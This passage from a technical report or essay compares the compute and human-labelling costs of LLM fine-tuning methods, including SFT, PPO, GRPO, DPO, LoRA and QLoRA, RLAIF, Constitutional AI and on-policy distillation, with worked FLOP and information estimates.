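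The share of time spent generating answers also depends on their length. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes two models trained to reason in Cantonese, generation took 37% of the reinforcement-learning time for the 8-billion-parameter model when the length limit was 4,096 tokens. In a later run with a limit of 16,384 tokens and several other changes, generation took 81% of the time in a typical step. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports over 95% with limits of 32,000 tokens or more. At 37%, the PPO example would take 28 hours, which may be more accurate for 500-token chat answers. As answers get longer, FLOP rise roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, but hours rise faster because fewer answers fit in memory and the wait for the longest ones grows.

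### FLOP, GPU-hours, memory and dollars

FLOP count arithmetic operations and do not depend on the chip, so they are the best unit for comparing methods over several years. GPU-hours also include a chip's idle time. Peak memory determines how few GPUs can run the job, and dollars measure what those GPUs cost.

A change can improve one of these and worsen another. In speculative decoding, a fast draft model guesses the next few tokens and the policy checks them all at once. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that this made whole training steps 1.35 to 1.41 times faster with no visible change in accuracy. It probably raises the FLOP count, though, because the draft model adds computation and the policy rejects some of the guesses. Developers can also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the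 backward pass, which can raise training compute from $6N$ to about $8N$ FLOPs per token.

In a common setup, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory for its weight, gradient and optimizer state, while a frozen parameter takes 2. With 8-billion-parameter models, SFT therefore needs about 128 gigabytes before processing any text, DPO 144, GRPO 160 and PPO 288, compared with the 80 gigabytes usually available on an H100 GPU.

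*CantoneseLLM v2* reports hitting this limit with DPO on its larger model, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. The run had only 14,679 pairs but ran out of memory on 16 GPUs, so the team moved it to 32. It used 115 GPU-hours, more than the 107 for the same model's supervised fine-tuning. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes lowering peak memory by running the reference copy over the data beforehand and storing its scores, which leaves the FLOP for a single pass unchanged.

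Dollar cost is the least reliable measure of progress in methods, because it also falls as hardware improves. If a team ran the $4.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP supervised job on Nvidia A100s, whose peak is 312 trillion FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation and an invented price of $4 an hour, it would take 107 hours and cost about $430. A later team using the same method on H100s at $2 an hour would need 34 hours and pay about $67, less than a sixth as much.

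Comparing FLOP, or pricing both runs at one rate on the same chip, keeps market changes out of the comparison. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small model trained on a tight budget, takes a similar approach by applying standard rental rates to the GPU-hours of competing models. Prices calculated this way are not what the developers paid.

### What the final run leaves out

Most papers report the compute of the run that produced the finished model. That figure is useful to someone who wants to repeat the recipe, but developing the recipe took more compute. The *CantoneseLLM v2* team needed four attempts at one reinforcement-learning run, and the first three used about 775 GPU-hours. Including them raises the reinforcement-learning total for both models from 1,697 GPU-hours to 2,472.

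Tuning and side experiments can use more compute than failed runs. *AgriManager* (2026), which trains language models on farm-management tasks, reports 1,054 GPU-hours for the runs in its main results and 7,721 for the whole project. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examined the development of the speech model Moshi and found that only four of 1,472 failed runs took more than a GPU-year, compared with 13 of 80 ablations, in which researchers change or remove an ingredient to see what it contributes.

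Synthetic data also takes compute to make. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a recipe that trains small models entirely on machine-written text. The project used 16,044 GPU-hours, including 10,804 to generate text and 4,936 to train models. This count is more complete than usual, but it still excludes the calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that supplied data for the models that wrote the text.

Papers also often omit the compute used by judge models. A reward model scores an answer in one pass, but a judge that explains its verdict must also generate the explanation. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter judge processes a 200-token prompt and a 500-token answer, then generates 300 tokens. That takes $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, about twice what PPO uses on the same answer when all its models have 8 billion parameters.

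In distillation, a teacher model supplies the training signal. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) gives the compute for on-policy distillation as $10N_s + 2N_t$ per token, where $N_s$ is the student's size and $N_t$ the teacher's. With an 8-billion-parameter student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher, the teacher's forward pass makes up 64% of this compute. The formula does not include the compute used to train the teacher.

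Whether to count the teacher's training depends on the question. A university lab that downloads a free teacher can ignore that training, since the lab doesn't have to do it. But leaving it out of an estimate of how much compute the whole field needs to reach a given quality level makes the estimate far too low. If a teacher is used to train many students, its training compute can be divided among them, provided the paper reports how many there are.

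### A checklist for claims of cheapness

1. **Check that both methods reached the same quality,** in preference and in accuracy.
2. **Recompute the FLOP** from the model sizes, the tokens and the number of passes. If the paper's total is much lower, a step is probably missing. *Planner-R1* (2025), for example, takes its totals from training software that logs only the policy updates, and says that generation and reference scoring are not in them.
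3. **Distrust counts of samples or training steps.** In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a method that needs no backward pass sampled 4.7 times as many answers as GRPO, yet GRPO used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many FLOP.
4. **Look for the same unit, chip, utilisation and price on both sides.** If only dollars fell, the cause may be the hardware market.
5. **See which FLOP the paper matched.** *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) equalises training compute and leaves generation out. There the choice works against the new method, which generates fewer tokens, but for a method that samples more it would hide the extra cost.
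6. **Find where the count stops.** *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) reports the cost both up to the best checkpoint and for the full run. The first figure is fair only if the developers could have known when to stop.
7. **Compare the tuning.** A new method after a long search will usually beat an old one at its default settings, and the search itself took compute.
8. **Ask who paid for the data, the judge and the teacher.** If the new method uses a stronger model's output and the old one did not, that model's compute belongs in the comparison, or the claim should apply only to developers who already have access to such a model.

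## Counting the human input

Human input has no natural unit like the FLOP for compute. Papers count prompts, comparisons, hours or dollars, and a method that looks efficient on one count can look wasteful on another. Counting is even harder now that language models do much of the judging, because a method can use no new human labels and still rely on the human judgements that went into training the judge model.

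### Prompts, comparisons, hours and dollars

Suppose two hypothetical recipes reach the same win rate from the same base model. One uses 10,000 comparisons, two for each of 5,000 prompts, and each comparison takes a minute. The other uses 3,000 written critiques, one per prompt, and each critique takes five minutes. Crowd workers make the comparisons for $20 an hour, while the critiques need more skilled writers, who are paid $40 an hour.

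| Unit | Comparison recipe | Critique recipe | Efficiency gain from critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1.7 |
| Pieces of feedback | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Hours | 167 | 250 | 0.67 |
| Dollars | $3,333 | $10,000 | 0.33 |

A paper could report a threefold gain by counting pieces of feedback or a threefold loss by counting dollars. The critiques would save time only if people wrote each one in under 3 minutes 20 seconds.

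Hours are the best unit of human input for a trend over several years, as FLOP are for compute, because dollar costs change with wages and vendors' prices even when the method stays the same. But most papers report only the number of items. A developer with a fixed budget may care more about dollars. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) derives a method for splitting a fixed annotation budget between pairwise preferences and correct answers supplied by people.

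The finished dataset understates the human work behind it, whatever unit is used to count that work. Lambert says a small contract for preference data costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks. He expects teams to throw away more of the early batches than the later ones, and thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that no final model used. He also names writing prompts as a main use of human data today, so a recipe without human labels may still depend on human writing.

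Comparisons also go out of date. They work best when the answers being compared come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a developer cannot simply reuse an old set for a new model. Example answers for supervised fine-tuning do not have this restriction, so an old set can keep lowering the cost of new models. A count of newly collected data would miss that contribution.

### Noise and the information in a comparison

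A comparison carries at most one bit of information, and less when annotators make mistakes. Published agreement rates suggest they make many. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) cites an agreement rate of 73–77% for a set of summary comparisons that OpenAI released in 2020. In *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023), three students compared 400 pairs of chat answers, with ties allowed. Any two students agreed on 55–58% of the pairs, where random choice would give 33%.

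Agreement between people can be converted into information with some assumptions. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, each annotator picks it with probability $p$, and they err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}.$$

If two annotators agree 75% of the time, each is right about 85% of the time. The information in one comparison is the full bit minus the uncertainty that this error rate leaves:

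$$I = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 1 - 0.60 = 0.40 \text{ bits.}$$

So 10,000 such comparisons carry about 4,000 bits. Each comparison would carry 0.36 bits at InstructGPT's agreement rate and 0.23 bits at 65% agreement.

Collecting several judgements on one pair of responses gives less training information than collecting one judgement on each of several pairs. A majority vote of three annotators would be right 94% of the time and carry 0.68 bits, while single judgements on three different pairs would carry a total of 1.2 bits. This supports the InstructGPT team's choice to collect one judgement for most comparisons. Repeated votes may still be worth paying for in a test set, where a wrong label distorts the measurement.

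The 0.40 figure also applies only when both answers are equally likely to be better before the comparison. If a reward model correctly gives one answer a 90% chance of being better, the same comparison adds only about 0.15 bits, so it can help to label pairs whose results are harder to predict.

Independence is the weakest of the assumptions. Annotators who all favour longer answers will agree often, which will make their judgements seem more informative about quality than they are. When two people disagree about a joke, perhaps neither has made an error. This makes $I$ most useful for measuring one set of comparisons against another, and much less useful for judging written criticism.

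### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced some of Anthropic's human comparisons with AI feedback. They started with an assistant trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. For each harmful request, they had it write an answer, then criticise and rewrite that answer four times, each time using one of 16 written principles. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

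The new model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model, the feedback model, used a randomly selected principle to choose the less harmful one. These choices replaced human harmlessness labels in the reward model's training data, and the rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

The reward model trained on 182,831 comparisons made by the feedback model and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, which were 43% of the total. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts. The abstract's claim that the only human oversight came from the list of principles is true of the harmlessness labels, but not of the assistant as a whole.

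Crowd workers rated the assistant trained on AI labels as more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. The instructions had also changed, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of using AI labels. The earlier labellers had tended to reward evasive refusals, but the researchers told the new testers to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained any objection. New human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap. Still, a developer using AI labels can revise the principles and generate new labels without the extra round of human labelling that the older method would need.

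### The direct test of AI labels

Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of labels more directly. They asked PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, to judge pairs of answers that people had already judged. They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged its probabilities for each answer to reduce the effect of position. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of a much smaller PaLM 2 model. Human raters judged about 2,000 test cases, with three raters per case.

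| Result | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the SFT model | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the SFT model | 64% | 63% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices: summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices: helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% |
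| Reward model's accuracy on human choices: harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% |

In direct comparisons, raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately on every task, yet the finished assistants were as good or better. Judging the AI labels by reward-model accuracy alone would therefore have underrated them.

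The researchers estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. Labelling the 92,000 pairs in the summary dataset would therefore cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with humans. The AI estimate uses GPT-4's 2023 prices, although PaLM 2 did the labelling, and the human estimate uses Google Cloud's per-word rate. Neither estimate includes the cost of setting up the labelling or training the annotators.

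One comparison in the paper probably overstates how well the AI judge agrees with people. The judge matched human choices on summaries 78% of the time, slightly above the 73–77% agreement between people. But the researchers had kept only summary pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident, which are likely easier to judge. On helpful dialogue, where they applied no such filter, the judge matched human choices 69.1% of the time with the best prompt.

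The judge did not need to be larger than the policy. When the two were the same size, the trained model still beat the SFT model on summaries 68% of the time. In another version, the starting model scored its own answers to helpfulness prompts during training, and the trained model beat it 66% of the time, though the starting model had already been through instruction tuning.

### UltraFeedback and AI feedback at scale

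Cui and colleagues used AI feedback to build a public dataset. They took 63,967 instructions from six existing collections and sampled four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique of it. That gave more than a million pieces of feedback on 255,864 answers.

A reward model trained only on these scores predicted human choices with 66.8% accuracy, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Adding three public datasets of human preferences to the training data raised this to 71.0%. Nearly all of the improvement was on the three test sets that matched the added data. On the fourth, which the researchers had kept out of training, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. So the model probably learned mainly what those particular groups of people preferred from the human data.

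The researchers then trained a 13-billion-parameter assistant with PPO, and its average win rate on three chat benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. This is weaker evidence for AI feedback alone than it looks, because they used the reward model trained on both kinds of data, and GPT-4 both supplied the feedback and judged the results. Human raters checked 266 comparisons and gave the trained assistant a similar average win rate, 64.3% against GPT-4's 67.3%, but on one benchmark they gave it 46.3% where GPT-4 gave it 61.0%.

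More AI labels cannot fix a consistent disagreement between an AI judge and people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats the judge as a proxy for the probability that people prefer an answer, and examines how the proxy's bias affects what the model learns. Independent human errors tend to cancel out as the dataset grows. But if a judge consistently overrates one style of answer, the model will learn that preference more reliably as the judge's labels accumulate.

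### Rubrics, routing and label-free rewards

Developers have since extended AI feedback to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model uses to grade an answer. Lambert describes rubric-based rewards as a way to use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program cannot check. If a model also writes the rubric, people may only need to write a few instructions and do some checking.

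Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Skywork-Reward-V2* while building a set of 26 million curated preference pairs. For each pair, a language model listed the qualities a good answer should have and wrote a guideline for choosing between the two answers. Annotators corrected these notes on the pairs they checked.

| How people checked the pairs | Reward model's average benchmark score |
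|---|---|
| No new pairs (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also saw the model-written notes | 72.1 |
| Also used search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The researchers used a different subset of pairs for each way of working, and reward models trained on those subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the checking. The 0.4-point gain from unaided checking could therefore be noise, but the gain with the full set of tools is much too large to be noise. The annotators had to make the final decision themselves, and Liu and colleagues count all of this work, including the part done with tools, as human annotation. An hour of labelling in 2025 could include a good deal of AI work that an hour in 2022 did not, so even hours, the best unit for a long trend, are hard to compare across years.

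In a related experiment, filtering new data with language models alone added 0.1 points, while human filtering added 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled added 0.9 points compared with using the models alone. A modest number of human labels can therefore improve a much larger number of AI labels, at least as measured by reward-model benchmarks.

Another way to use fewer human labels is to reserve them for difficult items. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels everything, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They use the reward model's scores to find labels that are probably wrong, send those items to people, and repeat. The paper reports matching the quality of full human annotation while avoiding most of the human work. A fair count of that work should include any labels used to tune the process, and should be in hours,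 because the hard items left for people probably take longer to label.

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, do without labels altogether. A separate model, the verifier, reads each answer, and the reward for a token is how probable the verifier finds it:

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{verifier}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. They used this reward with GRPO to train small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, without using its scores. The trained models beat the original models in every comparison, according to two AI judges.

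The paper also claims to match DPO without preference labels, but its model won only 44.0% of direct comparisons with the DPO model on 805 prompts. That is below an even split by more than the margin of error, which is about 3.4 points. The two models were closer when each was compared with the same third model, winning 36.2% and 37.6% of the time.

The training run was label-free, but the verifier was an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma. The reward pushes the policy towards answers the verifier might have written, so the method closely resembles distillation. In a test with one small policy, a verifier with random weights produced a 55.8% win rate over the starting model, while the best trained verifier produced 70.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from what the verifier had learned, including whatever it had learned from people.

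### Whether the need has fallen or moved

One reading of these results is that fine-tuning needs less human data than it used to. The best evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who held the pairs fixed and got equally good assistants without human preference labels. In the basic version of *Constitutional AI*, the feedback model was pretrained but had never trained on human preferences. It judged answers using the principles and a few worked examples, so some of this ability evidently comes from pretraining.

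On the other reading, the human data now goes into training the judge or teacher model. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF before Cui and colleagues used it. The assistant that rewrote harmful answers for Bai and colleagues had learned from human helpfulness comparisons, and PaLM 2 and Gemma had both been instruction-tuned. Liu and colleagues also got only a tiny gain from language models working alone, which suggests that AI judges do not yet supply everything that careful annotators do, although the judges in that study may have been weak.

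Whether to count the human labels used to train the judge depends on the question, as it does with a teacher's training compute. A developer who already has access to a good judge needs far fewer new labels, but that does not mean the field could have reached the same point with fewer labels in total. Testing this would require training judges of the same size on different amounts of human data and comparing the resulting assistants, which none of these experiments did.

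### Recording both counts

A forecaster should keep two counts for every recipe. **Direct human input** is everything people produced for the recipe, including discarded work: prompts, example answers, comparisons, criticism and written principles. The forecaster should record it in hours where possible, along with the number of items. **Inherited human input** is the human data that went into any judge, teacher or already fine-tuned starting model. Labels used only to evaluate the finished assistant belong in a separate entry, because the old and new recipes both need them.

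| Recipe | Direct human input | Source of inherited human input |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* | 135,296 comparisons, 42,496 harmful prompts, helpfulness prompts, 16 principles | The helpful RLHF assistant |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, summaries | Reddit posts and summaries, instructions for the judge | Instruction-tuned PaLM 2 |
| *UltraFeedback*, PPO assistant | Existing prompts, three public sets of human preferences | GPT-4, the other answering models and the starting assistant |
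| *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning*, pretrained starting models | Existing prompts | Instruction-tuned Gemma |

The same human data should not be counted twice. For example, the helpful assistant in *Constitutional AI* was trained on helpfulness comparisons that may also appear in the direct count.

The two counts can give opposite answers. Suppose an old recipe needed 30,000 comparisons and a new one needs 3,000, plus a judge whose developer used 600,000 (all invented numbers). The new recipe needs one-tenth as much direct input. If 100 assistants share the judge, each one's share of the judge's data is 6,000 comparisons, so the new recipe uses 9,000 in total, or 30% as many as the old one. If only 10 share it, each one's share is 60,000, and the new recipe uses about twice as much human data as the old one.

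The inherited count is often impossible to fill in, and the right entry is then "unknown" rather than zero. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

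## Checking claims of cheaper computation

Developers credit several methods with making fine-tuning cheaper, but the methods save different resources. Low-rank adaptation mainly saves memory, and direct preference optimization mainly saves the time a model spends generating answers. On-policy distillation can save most of the training compute if someone has already trained a better model to learn from. A method that saves a lot of one resource may save little of another, or even use more of it.

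### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $k$ and $A$ is $k$ by $d$. The developer chooses the rank $k$, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together make up the adapter. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together have $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 131{,}072$ weights, about 0.8% as many.

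Compute falls much less than that. For every token, full fine-tuning does three calculations of $d^2$ multiply-adds with each matrix, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. LoRA can skip only the one that works out how to change $W$, because the frozen matrix still shapes the output and still has to pass the error back to earlier layers. With the adapter's own cost added, the share of compute that remains is

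$$\frac{2d^2 + 6dk}{3d^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2k}{d}$$

This count comes from *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers a fine-tuning service. For the matrix above, the share is 67.4% at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256, so efficiency improves by a factor of just under 1.5 at best. The gain is smaller in reinforcement learning, because generating and scoring answers takes as much compute as before. GRPO would go from about $12N$ FLOP per token to $10N$, a factor of 1.2.

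LoRA reduces memory use much more than computation. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 gigabytes. A rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 44 million parameters, so LoRA needs 16 gigabytes for the frozen weights and 0.7 for the adapter. That fits on one H100 with plenty of room for the text. A lab with a single GPU can then do a job that used to need several, although the number of FLOP barely changes.

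QLoRA, the 2023 method behind the Guanaco assistants, reduces the memory for the frozen weights as well. A 65-billion-parameter model takes up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. QLoRA stores each frozen weight in 4 bits, reducing the total to 32.5 gigabytes. Every block of 64 weights also shares a scaling constant. At 32 bits each, these constants would add half a bit per weight, or about 4 gigabytes. QLoRA compresses them to about 1 gigabyte in a step called double quantization.

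On a 48-gigabyte GPU, that leaves about 14 gigabytes for the adapter, its optimizer state and the intermediate results. QLoRA's developers did fine-tune a model of this size in under 48 gigabytes, as Türkoğlu notes. They say ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning takes more than 780 gigabytes, or about 12 bytes per parameter. At 16 bytes per parameter, it would take 1,040 gigabytes.

QLoRA requires slightly more arithmetic than LoRA because the GPU has to convert the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. The evidence on quality is also incomplete. According to Türkoğlu, 4-bit training with double quantization matched 16-bit training on MMLU, but QLoRA's developers did not establish that it matches full fine-tuning at 33 or 65 billion parameters. Guanaco's chat scores varied too much with the judge and the prompts to settle this.

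### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines compared LoRA, at ranks from 1 to 512, with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for every condition. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a team that reused its full fine-tuning rate would have wrongly concluded that LoRA learns badly.

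*LoRA Without Regret* tested supervised fine-tuning with one pass over each of two datasets, the Tülu 3 instruction data and a collection of reasoning examples called OpenThoughts3. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same pace. Lower-rank LoRA kept up at first, then fell behind, and it did so sooner at lower ranks. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a small independent replication on a 4-billion-parameter model, also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small datasets.

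The researchers attribute the slowdown to the adapter running out of capacity. Earlier work found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical fine-tuning dataset contains about 1 bit per token that the model could not have predicted. By these estimates, a rank-16 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has room for about 90 million tokens. InstructGPT's 620,000 tokens of human-written answers would fit into a rank-1 adapter, which has 3 million parameters. A billion tokens would need a rank of about 180, which would raise the share of compute that remains to 75%. These figures are rough, because a model can learn to answer well without memorising every token.

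Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity. If each answer gets only a right-or-wrong reward, the model can learn at most about 1 bit from it. One of the runs used 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers to each, or at most about 320,000 bits in total. Even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning there, within the noise. All of these reinforcement-learning tests were on maths, so applying the result to a chat assistant is an extrapolation, but a plausible one, because a reward model's score also carries only a few bits.

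Thinking Machines found several conditions under which LoRA does worse:

- **Too much data for the adapter.** LoRA does not hit a wall, but each further step teaches it less than full fine-tuning would learn.
- **Large batches.** When a training step combined many examples, LoRA's loss rose more than full fine-tuning's, and a higher rank did not help.
- **Adapters on the attention layers only.** These did worse than adapters on the other main layers (the MLP layers), even with the same number of trained parameters. Many earlier papers had used attention-only adapters, so some old results make LoRA look worse than it is.

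Thinking Machines' next study, *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), includes a case well outside the safe range. After supervised training on 400,000 reasoning prompts, a rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13% on competition maths. The student's reported compute implies about 8 billion tokens of training, including any repeats, or about 45 times the adapter's estimated capacity. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested continued pretraining on even more data, about 20 billion tokens. Thinking Machines says researchers agree that LoRA falls short in this kind of training.

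For supervised fine-tuning, "matching" here means reaching the same loss, the quantity that training reduces. Nobody judged the finished assistants' answers. Equal loss on Tülu 3's data makes equally good answers likely, but a forecaster who uses win rate and accuracy to hold quality constant would still need to measure both.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same penalised objective as RLHF. For one prompt $x$, that is the average over the policy's answers of

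$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Now define another policy, $\pi^*$, by raising the reference copy's probability for answers with high scores:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the first expression turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

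The first term does not depend on the policy. The average of the second is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the policy that RLHF is looking for. Solving its definition for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $\log Z(x)$ cancels out. Putting the policy in training in the place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy:

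$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start, the policy equals the reference copy and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The difference inside the brackets is then 0.46 and the loss is 0.49. The calculation uses only two probabilities for each answer and doesn't require a reward model or sampling.

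DPO and PPO are meant to produce the same policy, but they can produce different ones because a real dataset contains only two answers to each prompt. The DPO loss gives no direct information about the many other answers the policy could write. PPO samples and scores new answers throughout training, so it can penalise a fault that appears along the way, as long as the reward model gives answers with that fault low scores.

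### What DPO saves and what it costs

The first evidence suggested that DPO did not reduce quality. Türkoğlu reports that in the original paper's summarisation test, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. The largest models the paper tested had 6 billion parameters.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares the two methods more carefully. The researchers started from Tülu 2 13B, an assistant built on Llama 2, and used five preference datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 comparisons. For each dataset, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO, using the same prompts and a reward model trained on the same comparisons. They tested every model on 11 benchmarks.

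| Category | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Overall | +0.7 |

PPO scored higher overall than DPO with all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Its average lead on AlpacaEval 2, the measure closest to chat preference, was 3.4 points. The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, compared with 56.8 for the starting model.

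On UltraFeedback, the best of these datasets, DPO training took 9 hours. PPO took 3 days, including about 10 hours for the reward model. The researchers do not give the number of chips used for DPO, but if it was the same as for PPO, DPO used about one-eighth of the chip time. However, the PPO model had a higher overall score, 62.2 compared with 61.0 for DPO.

A faster PPO run in the paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison. In the default setup, PPO spent more than 95% of its training time generating answers, in batches of 64 prompts. Raising the batch size to 512 cut the PPO stage from 60 hours to 12, and the overall score was 61.1, almost the same as DPO's. Including the reward model, PPO took 22 hours and DPO took 9, which makes DPO about 2.4 times as efficient. So most of the eightfold difference came from running PPO inefficiently and from stopping at a lower quality.

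DPO may have used more FLOP than PPO, even though it finished much sooner. The researchers trained DPO for three passes over the data, with two answers per prompt. At $8N$ per token, that comes to $48N$ for each token of answer length. PPO generated one answer per prompt and trained on it once, which took $18N$, and one pass of reward-model training on both answers adds $12N$, for a total of $30N$. If the answers were about equally long, DPO used 1.6 times as much arithmetic as PPO. The researchers describe PPO as much more expensive but did not measure FLOP.

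### The price of a fixed set of answers

The faster PPO run also suggests how much stale answers lower the score. With batches of 512 prompts, the policy had changed by the time it trained on the later answers in each batch, and its overall score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Writing four answers to each prompt, in batches of 256, raised the score to 61.4 and took 32 hours. These differences are small, and the paper gives both 61.7 and 62.2 for what seems to be the same default setup, so half a point could be noise.

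Other work from 2024 suggests that the performance lost by using cheaper training methods depends on where the answers come from. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which DPO did poorly when the comparisons were unlike anything the starting model would write. PPO and a version of DPO with regularly refreshed answers both did better. Tajwar and colleagues found that sampling from the current model matters most when the best answers are far from what the starting model usually produces.

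Refreshing the answers raises DPO's computation from $8N$ to $12N$ per token, the same as GRPO's, once generation and scoring are included. It also brings back the reward model and the slow generation step that DPO was meant to remove.

A model can get worse when it is fine-tuned on its own answers. Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer the Tülu 3 prompts, then used supervised fine-tuning to train the same model on those answers. Every useful learning rate made it worse at following instructions, though in theory the training should have changed nothing, because the model was already producing that text. The researchers attribute this to the slight difference between any finite batch and the model's true distribution, which causes the first updates to change the model a little, so that it is then training on the answers of an earlier version of itself.

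### On-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation, a student model trains on a teacher's written answers, so it sees only the situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, its training data doesn't show how to recover. Reinforcement learning avoids this by training on the student's own answers, but it gives only one reward for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long.

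In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades every token of it. Thinking Machines used this reward:

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is −2.3. If both assign it the same probability, the reward is zero. The label-free reward that Gorbett and Shirazi tested has only the first of these two terms.

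In one of the company's examples, a small student model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as an arithmetic problem. The teacher model, which takes the melting into account, gives its lowest grades to the words that start the wrong line of reasoning. It does not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the earlier words. A reward based only on the final answer could not have distinguished the words that led to the error from the answer that followed.

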